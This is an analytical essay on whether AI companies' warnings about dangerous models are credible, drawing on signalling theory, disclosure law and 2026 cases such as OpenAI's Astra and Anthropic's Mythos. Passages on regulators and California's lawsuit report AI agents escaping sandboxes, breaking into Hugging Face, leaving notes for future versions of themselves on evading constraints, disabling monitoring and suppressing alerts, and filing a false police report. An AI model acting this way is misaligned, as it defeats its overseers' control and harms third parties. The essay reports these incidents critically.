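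In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested this kind of cheap talk in a laboratory. Participants communicated more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games with only a babbling equilibrium, and adding a second audience changed what senders communicated to the first. These results support the basic mechanism, although the participants had far less at stake than an AI company does.

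Some warnings are not cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons exclude a firm's reported profits from their model because the firm's tax bill depends directly on the report, whatever the tax authority believes. Similarly, under OpenAI's own framework, a finding that a model is Critical directly triggers requirements for safeguards, while a forecast about future models does not. The finding therefore deserves more weight than the forecast, provided the company would face consequences for ignoring its framework.

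### Vagueness and silence

A company may do best by leaving both audiences uncertain. In another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, two employees are competing for one promotion, and each will stay as long as they have a reasonable chance of getting it. A boss who wants to keep both says nothing, because naming the winner would make the other leave.

An AI company can be in the same position. Suppose buyers will pay extra if they think the chance that its model is exceptionally capable is above 0.2, while regulators will intervene only if they think it is above 0.5. If both start at 0.3, the company can stay silent and get the higher price without restrictions. A vague warning that raises both estimates to 0.45 changes neither outcome. A precise finding would either push the estimates below 0.2, losing the company the higher price, or push them above 0.5, bringing restrictions.

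The literature on voluntary disclosure explains why silence can be hard to maintain. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. They assumed that information is verifiable, so a speaker can withhold it but cannot lie about it.

In a simple example, five companies each have a different verifiable safety score from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. If regulators assume that a silent company has the average score of 3, the companies with 4 and 5 will publish theirs. The average among the remaining three is 2, so the company with 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes. Only the company with the worst score stays silent, and everyone can infer its score. Economists call this unraveling.

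Real companies often stay silent without everyone assuming the worst. One explanation, which Ronald Dye offered in 1985, is that the audience may not know whether the company has any information to disclose. In the earlier example, the regulator put the chance of danger at 0.3. Suppose that only half of companies have tested their models, and that only those that found no danger publish their results. Out of 100 companies, all 30 with dangerous models stay silent, and so do 35 of the 70 with harmless models, because they have not tested. The chance that a silent company's model is dangerous is therefore 30/65, or about 0.46. If the regulator knew that every company had tested, it could conclude that any silent company's model was dangerous.

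A company with bad results can therefore stay silent and look like a company with no results. This also gives companies a reason to delay tests whose results they might not like. A rule requiring tests by a fixed date would make silence more revealing, even if companies did not have to publish the results.

Unraveling also depends on everyone agreeing about which results are good. A high score for hacking ability appeals to buyers but worries regulators. If people take silence to mean that a model is weak, a company with a dangerous model can avoid restrictions by saying nothing, though it loses some sales. If they take silence to mean that the model is dangerous, a company with a weak model can seem impressive by saying nothing. Either way, one of these companies has a reason to stay silent, so the pressure to disclose is weaker.

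Grossman and Milgrom's assumption also fits test results better than it fits warnings. Outsiders can check a score if they have access to the model and the test. They cannot check "we cannot rule it out" in the same way, because it describes the company's confidence. OpenAI had preliminary results for Astra but published no scores until September 1. Dye's explanation did not apply to this delay, since readers knew that tests had taken place. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for waiting, its warning without scores was closer to cheap talk than to disclosure.

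### What a pause can prove

A costly signal is an action that makes a claim believable because it would be too costly for someone whose claim was false. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell less productive applicants, worth 1 to the firm, from more productive ones, worth 2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this example does not raise their productivity. Each unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive one 0.5, counting effort and time as well as money.

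Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do better by taking the wage of 1. A more productive applicant would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do better by studying. The employer's belief about education turns out to be correct, although education taught nobody anything useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort the applicants the same way.

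The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. An expensive action is therefore informative only if it is more expensive for the people it is meant to expose.

A pause in development may not pass this test. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies earn their margins in the few months after a model's release, before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is costly. But the most dangerous models are often also the most valuable, so a company with a dangerous model may lose more revenue by waiting than one with a safe model. It also avoids the lawsuits, break-ins and other harm that an unsafe release might bring.

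Suppose a pause costs a company with a dangerous model 8 in sales but spares it 6 in expected harm, for a net cost of 2. A company with a harmless model loses 5 in sales and avoids no harm, so its net cost is 5. Because the pause costs less for the company with the dangerous model, it can signal that a model is dangerous. But if most of the harm would fall on other people, and that company expected to bear only 2 of it, its net cost would be 6, more than the 5 a company with a harmless model would lose by faking the signal. Liability for harm therefore makes a pause more informative, because it gives companies with dangerous models a reason to pause that others lack.

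A pause may also be better evidence about the company than about the model. Spence notes that education can signal suitability for some kinds of work but not for others, and similarly a pause might require little sacrifice from a cautious company, whatever its model can do. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, describes the aim of credible signaling as showing that a system, or the organization behind it, is not a significant danger to others. A company that warns and then pauses makes the unusual claim that its system may be dangerous but that the company can be trusted with it. An outsider might reasonably trust the company and remain unsure whether the system is dangerous.

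A costly signal can also stop being informative when everyone sends it. In another of Spence's equilibria, everyone gets some education because employers assume that anyone without it is less productive, so employers can't use education to identify productive workers. If the public came to expect a short pause before every major release, companies would pause to avoid looking reckless, and pausing would no longer distinguish one model from another.

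### When a false warning pays

These costs combine with the risk of exposure in a simple condition. Let b be the benefit of a false warning, k the cost of the pause that accompanies it, q the chance that outsiders expose it, and L the loss if they do. A false warning pays when

b > k + qL.

Suppose a company gains b = 10 from a false warning, loses k = 3 from the pause that goes with it, and would lose L = 20 if exposed. If the probability of exposure, q, is 0.2, the company expects to lose 3 + 4 = 7, which is less than it gains, so it benefits from the false warning. At q = 0.5, it expects to lose 3 + 10 = 13, so it does not benefit. The break-even point is q = 0.35. If q stayed at 0.2, deterring the company would require a loss of more than 6 from the pause or more than 35 from exposure.

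The chance of exposure, q, depends heavily on what the company said. If it reported that a model can attack a particular kind of system, outsiders can refute the finding once they can test the model. A "cannot rule out" statement is nearly impossible to refute, because it can be true of a harmless model. If q is close to zero, even a very large loss from exposure would deter few companies from giving a false warning, and the pause alone would have to cost more than 10 to deter them.

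Withholding a model is costly for the company but can also reduce the chance that a false warning is exposed. Suppose that withholding raises the company's upfront cost from 3 to 8, but limiting access to a small group of approved users lowers the probability of exposure, q, from 0.5 to 0.05. The expected cost of a false warning falls from 3 + 10 = 13 to 8 + 1 = 9, which is low enough to make the false warning worthwhile. In this example, withholding the model makes the warning a weaker signal, even though the upfront cost is higher. Giving independent testers access to the withheld model would restore much of the risk of exposure.

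AI companies release new models every few months, so part of L is the damage to the credibility of their next warning. Spence deliberately studied people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic release models often enough to build one, which should make them more careful, as long as audiences remember which earlier warnings turned out to be justified.

A false warning is unprofitable under this condition, but an honest company will not necessarily give a true one. If a true warning also forces the company into a pause that costs more than the warning is worth to it, the company will say nothing.

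Inexpensive gestures add little to a warning's credibility. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, showed that when speakers can conspicuously spend money to support their words, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk alone as the most they can spend approaches zero. Only the cost that a company incurs because of the warning counts toward k. OpenAI's two-week training pause may therefore add little to k, since the Hugging Face break-in at least partly caused it.

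### Costly signals from AI companies

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. In Spence's version, by contrast, applicants pay for education whatever happens later.

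The report describes four ways to create such a cost. A company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can pay a sunk cost upfront, such as building test facilities. It can accept installment costs, such as continuing verification of its systems, which it pays over time. Or it can take on reducible costs, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret, which it pays at first but may later recover.

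In one case study, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compare two companies. They judge that the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 was useful to researchers but less successful as a sign of the company's commitment to safety, because the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success had led competitors to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had delayed its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The case study treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible.

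Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Altman reportedly confronted her about the paper, arguing that it was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. His reported complaint did not address the paper's theory. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes how this dispute fed into the conflict over Altman's brief removal in November 2023.

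The Claude example is weaker than it first appears. Nobody outside Anthropic could know how much revenue the delay cost or whether the product was otherwise ready to sell. The delay's value as a signal also depended on Anthropic's later behavior. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then releasing models that did. If that is right, the delay showed what Anthropic was willing to do then but was a poor guide to what it would do later.

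Tying hands is also less informative when the company can later relax its commitment. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Under the revised policy, it would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company may have had sound reasons, since a delay by one developer does less good if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. But outsiders now have to judge how Anthropic sees its lead before they can tell whether the commitment applies.

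*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such commitments are especially fragile in AI. It uses the same four mechanisms to ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes a "power shift" problem, in which the gains from breaking a promise grow until they exceed any penalty set in advance, and a "type shift" problem, in which the people who made the promise leave or change their minds. The paper is about governments, but both problems plausibly apply to companies. A penalty that would deter a company with a modest product may not deter one whose next model is worth many times more. People also leave companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed several recent departures from OpenAI, including that of its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

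Toner herself saw OpenAI's pause in August 2026 as a positive sign, according to Axios. She argued that what matters is whether a company gives itself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because it has to, rather than how long it waits. Her standard is sensible for judging safety but harder to use for judging credibility, because outsiders can measure a delay more easily than they can tell whether the safety work was finished.

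More specific promises can make such judgments easier. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned broad commitments into criteria that outsiders could use to score companies. For example, a company that can cite only general cybersecurity practices gets no credit for protecting its model weights. Criteria like these raise q, the chance of exposure, without requiring a longer pause, but only if the company publishes enough for someone to apply them.

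## Regulators: notice, compliance and influence over rules

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish some of the information that outsiders need to check their promises. A company that warns of a dangerous model may therefore be meeting a legal duty. It may also be giving officials time to act or influencing the rules they write next. Notice to officials can be private, and it helps most when it is early and detailed. To meet a legal duty, a company must give the document the statute names to the recipients it specifies. Publicity is more useful for influencing future rules, because legislators listen to voters and the press as well as to agencies.

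### What the law requires before release

California's law, SB 53, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

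For unreleased models, SB 53 requires large developers to privately send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This duty comes closest to a pre-release warning, and a blog post does not satisfy it. It can be slow, because a company that found a new danger the day after sending its summary might not owe another for three months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it.

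Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but need not tell the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. To qualify, most incidents must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, although KQED reported that the law did not require the company to report it.

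When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta later said its systems had also hacked into places they shouldn't have. Companies had no general duty to publish such incidents, so a company's silence in July was poor evidence that it hadn't had any.

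SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a company that invented a catastrophic danger to impress investors would break it. A violation would be hard to prove if the company had said only that it could not rule the danger out. But the ban gives companies a reason to correct old statements, because a company that had described its models as below a threshold and then found contrary evidence would take a legal risk by repeating the description.

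Rating a model High or Critical can also turn a voluntary safeguard into a legal requirement, because SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (February 2026) covered an allegation that OpenAI had broken this law with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied.

The company still writes the framework and can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, KQED reported. A developer can therefore loosen part of what SB 53 requires of it without lobbying anyone, as long as it publishes the change.

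Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and requires published frameworks, but gives companies only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's law but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster called this the first such requirement in any state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

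The European Union requires notice earlier. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, so the notice is mainly about the model's size and need not cover any dangerous ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office their framework and, normally before release in the EU, a report on the model's risks. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

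| Rule | A public document meets the duty | Only a private report or access meets it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force | Safety framework and changes to it; risk summary with each new model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 1, 2027 | Safety framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Safety framework | Critical incidents; access for independent auditors from 2028 |
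| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed | Notice that a model meets the threshold; full framework and model report; serious incidents |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the public that a model still in development may be dangerous. OpenAI's August 7 post about Astra therefore looks like an attempt to notify regulators, influence the rules or both, but hardly like compliance. Claude Mythos Preview is less clear. SB 53 counts supplying a model to outside users as deployment, even if the developer picks them, so Anthropic probably had to publish a risk summary for Mythos. But the law did not require Anthropic to withhold the model from everyone else.

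### Federal review and the White House accord

The federal arrangements are voluntary, including the review of up to 30 days that Astra went through before release. The review itself gave officials no power to stop the release if they disliked what they found. A public warning strengthens their position a little, because once OpenAI had said that Astra might be Critical and promised government tests, it could not easily have skipped them.

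Companies also use their meetings with officials to lobby. Shortly after the break-in, Altman was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Officials who learned of Astra's abilities during his trip heard about them from someone who wanted to release the model. They therefore have reason to do their own testing, even if the information is accurate.

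On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The accord is nonbinding, as KPBS noted. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

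### What officials did after warnings

The clearest case of officials acting on a warning came in April 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large US banks to discuss the cyber risks of Mythos, Bloomberg reported. No law required them to act. They passed the warning on to companies that had systems to protect while Anthropic was still limiting who could use the model. It is harder to establish whether the banks then fixed flaws any faster, since banks rarely publish such details.

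OpenAI's forecast of December 2025 produced a much milder response. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, classified the forecast as an "AI Hazard". OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) explains that the label applied because there were credible warnings of future harm but no harm had yet occurred. The entry recorded the warning without testing whether it was right.

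State attorneys general acted more forcefully in August 2026, but they were responding to the break-in. In a letter dated August 3, four days before the first Astra warning, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the Federal Trade Commission later opened an industry-wide investigation.

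Officials unsurprisingly reacted more strongly to the actual break-in than to the forecast. A break-in involves a victim, a sequence of events and laws that may already apply, whereas officials have to work out what to do about a possibility.

The request to stop the tests also shows how one official aim can obstruct another. Stopping the hacking tests altogether would remove one source of danger, but OpenAI would also lose much of the evidence behind its warnings, and "we cannot rule it out" would stay true for longer. The attorneys general left room for compromise by asking OpenAI to stop the tests only until it could show that it could run them safely.

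Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, the text of the letter, calls on governments to coordinate cyber defense at local, national and international levels and to share usable intelligence about threats. It also calls for making AI-powered defenses accessible to operators of critical infrastructure. Some of the signatories sell such defenses, so officials who followed the advice could improve their networks' security while also increasing those companies' sales.

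### The regulatory capture argument

Critics say the warnings are really aimed at lawmakers. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a technology investor, accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he said was damaging startups. In November 2026, he used the term "regulatory capture" for a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to pace AI development.

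Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related charge in November 2025, just after Anthropic reported that state-backed Chinese hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign. A US senator was alarmed by the report, and LeCun told him that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun said they were using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". The report concerned the misuse of a released model, but his argument would apply equally to a warning about an unreleased one.

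The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In AI, large companies would benefit through fixed compliance costs. Suppose complying with a rule costs any developer $5 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25 percent. The large company might gladly pay if the rule drove the startup out of the market. It would need to frighten lawmakers into passing the rule, which a warning about its own model could do.

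Exempting small companies breaks this mechanism. Under SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the startup in the example pays nothing toward the framework and the risk summaries, and a company just above the threshold pays at most 1 percent. Amodei cited the exemption in his reply to Sacks in October 2025. Smaller companies may still bear some costs, because a startup approaching the threshold has to prepare for the duties in advance, and large customers may ask exempt suppliers for the same documents. Both costs are far smaller than Sacks's charge suggests.

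The exemption does less to address LeCun's concern, which is about how a company distributes its model rather than how large the company is. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor everyone who runs it or withdraw it later. A rule requiring either would effectively ban open release, even for a company as large as Meta. SB 53 does not have this effect because it requires disclosure, not recall, but a future law based on fears about Mythos or Astra might.

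The critics also had commercial interests. Sacks's background was in venture capital, and Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models. Disqualifying speakers for having such interests would exclude nearly everyone in this dispute.

### Which rules the companies backed

The companies' record on particular rules is better evidence than their stated intentions.

| Rule | Who is covered | Company positions |
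|---|---|---|
| Licensing proposal, US Senate hearing, 2023 | Developers above a certain level of AI capability | Altman proposed it |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Mainly companies with more than $500 million in revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI says it did not oppose it |
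| EU code of practice, safety chapter, 2025 | Developers of the largest models that choose to sign | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed; Meta refused |

Altman's licensing proposal fits the capture argument best. A license is a classic barrier to entry, and a threshold based on capability could apply to a small company that built a powerful model cheaply. Altman did say the rules should not burden startups working below the threshold.

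The California bills fit less well. SB 1047 would have placed the heaviest duties on the largest developers, several of which fought it. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that it focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that such rules crush startups. Newsom signed SB 53 the following year, after legislators softened it to overcome industry pushback, KQED reported.

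OpenAI's part in that pushback is disputed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, alleges that OpenAI wrote to Newsom to "gut" the bill, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin says OpenAI wanted to exempt companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating AI from all the requirements. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company had opposed the bill. *More on OpenAI's Paranoid Lawfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the letter "deeply bad faith".

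Such an exemption would have helped large companies more than SB 53 itself did. The bill already spared small companies its main duties, so the exemption would mostly have freed large ones that had a relationship with federal testers. If Calvin's description is right, OpenAI was trying to weaken the rules in its own favor, which is also regulatory capture, but of a different kind from the one Sacks and LeCun describe.

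The dates also limit what the warnings could have caused. New York's legislature passed its first version of RAISE in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Both came before OpenAI's December forecast about cybersecurity, and long before Mythos and Astra. The biology warnings of May and June 2025 could have had some influence on SB 53, but its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had been working on such legislation since 2024. The cyber warnings could have affected Illinois's law and the White House accord. But the accord also followed a summer in which AI systems broke into real companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-ins.

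### How a warning becomes evidence

Sacks and LeCun suspect the companies of exaggerating, but a plaintiff may do better by treating their warnings as true. In court, a warning can show that a company knew about a danger and could have foreseen the harm. California's hearsay rule, which excludes many statements made outside court, does not stop a plaintiff from using a company's own words against it. A warning can also make a false assurance look worse, because a company's claim that it tests its models in secure conditions matters more if it has also said that they are dangerous.

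In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups used this reasoning to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups summarize the companies' warnings of catastrophe and then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

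Many of these quotations are weak evidence of a legal violation. Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, long before OpenAI had a model that could break into computer systems. A forecast about AI in general does not show that a company ran a particular test carelessly. The groups try to connect the quotations to company conduct by citing actual incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

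The state attorneys general had more specific grounds for telling OpenAI in August that it had been "on notice of the risks". They quoted press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. They also cited earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Such evidence shows that OpenAI knew of a fault in its own systems, whereas a public warning about AI-powered hacking shows only that it understood the general danger.

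Disclosures after an incident can also guide investigators. In a subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the incident partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post about it. The 15 attorneys general quoted the same post when listing the records that OpenAI had to keep. Without the post, they would have had to describe events inside OpenAI that they could not observe.

### California's suit against OpenAI

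California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, 2026, relies partly on OpenAI's earlier warnings. The introduction to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had been "warning of the risks of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade" while assuring the public that it had suitable safeguards. Bonta calls those assurances misleading. He uses the warnings to support his claim that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous.

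The introduction refers to the warnings only as a group. OpenAI's December 2025 forecast would suit Bonta's argument well because it came seven months before the break-in. The August 7 Astra warning is less useful because it came after the break-in and cannot show what OpenAI knew beforehand, although it might matter to claims about tests OpenAI ran later.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's more recent disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two of them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The public can learn about the risk from both reports, and the state can use them to argue that the risk continues.

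The case could probably proceed without the warnings. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If he can prove this, it will do more to establish fault than general statements about hacking.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation and said it had briefed Bonta's office several times, according to Myrow. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. However, KPBS reported that OpenAI did tell his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California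 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The suit makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, but none directly under SB 53. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count misleading statements differently and reach a much larger total. Bonta also seeks court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices and any profits from the alleged misconduct, either of which could cost the company far more. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

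Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. A settlement could prevent that. If the documents become public, they may show what OpenAI's staff believed about its models when the company issued its warnings, which outsiders have so far had to guess.

Suits like these may make companies more reluctant to warn, since each warning adds to the record of what a company knew. But Bonta's main complaint is that OpenAI failed to do what it had said it was doing, and keeping quiet about the danger would not fix that. SB 53 also limits what a company gains by keeping quiet, because the company's summaries of internal risk are in the state's files even if it tells the public nothing.

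## Customers and investors: a warning as evidence of capability

A warning that counts against a company in court can also help it win customers. Few businesses can test a model before it goes on sale, so they rely on benchmark scores, demonstrations and whatever the developer tells them. A buyer who believes a developer's claim that a model can break into well-defended software can infer that the model is extremely good at reading and writing code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, attributed the model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a company with no interest in hacking could reasonably conclude that the model would be good at programming.

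A warning about hacking can also increase the need for the product. Suppose a hospital group expects a serious break-in to cost $40 million and puts the chance of one in the next year at 2 percent, an expected loss of $800,000. A security tool that would stop a quarter of such break-ins is worth $200,000 to it. An AI company then announces that its new model finds flaws that human experts have missed for decades, and that attackers will soon have similar models. The hospital group now puts the chance of a break-in at 4 percent, which raises its expected loss to $1.6 million. It also thinks a tool built on the new model would stop half of such break-ins, so that tool is worth $800,000 to it. The higher estimate of risk doubles the value of a security tool, and the belief that the new tool works better doubles it again.

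Biological warnings don't have this second effect on most customers. They may persuade a drug company that a model understands biology, but a bank can't buy protection against an engineered virus from an AI developer.

Restricted access gives buyers a reason to hurry. If attackers will have an equally capable model within a year, a security team that gets access now has up to a year to find and fix flaws in its systems, and one that waits six months loses six months of that time. Restriction also lets the developer choose famous first users, whose names reassure later buyers. But buyers without access can't test the developer's claims, so they have to rely more on the warning and the list of users.

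### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-known warning became public by accident. On March 26, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had left a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that anyone could search. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft predicted a wave of models able to "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic's spokesperson called the model "a step change" and the most capable the company had built, and said early access customers were already trying it.

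The leak is poor evidence of what Anthropic privately believed. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that two versions of the same post leaked, identical except for the model's name, and that Anthropic described them as early drafts of content it was considering for publication. The drafts show that the company had planned to talk about the danger before anyone forced it to comment.

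Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview 12 days later, on April 7. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available and would instead supply it for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

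The announcement contained more evidence than OpenAI's first warning about Astra four months later. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the third example, the model combined several flaws in the core of Linux to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine.

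For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once the maintainers have fixed a flaw and Anthropic has released the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text is the one Anthropic had in April. This lets people check the claims later without helping attackers in the meantime.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations. Divided evenly among roughly 50 initial partners, the credits would come to about $2 million each. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value if its prices include a profit margin. They also worked like a free trial, since the company had already published the price partners would pay afterwards.

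| Model | Who could use it | Price per million input/output tokens | Compared with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anyone | $5/$25 | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, from April 7 | $25/$125 after the free credits | 5 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, from June 9 | $10/$50 | 2 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners, from June 9 | $10/$50 | 2 times |

Prices per token are only a rough guide to what customers spend. As The Decoder noted, the real cost depends on how many tokens a model uses for each task.

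On June 2, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to about 150 more organizations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The same post promoted Claude Security, a tool that readers without access to Mythos could buy to find and patch flaws using the company's publicly available models.

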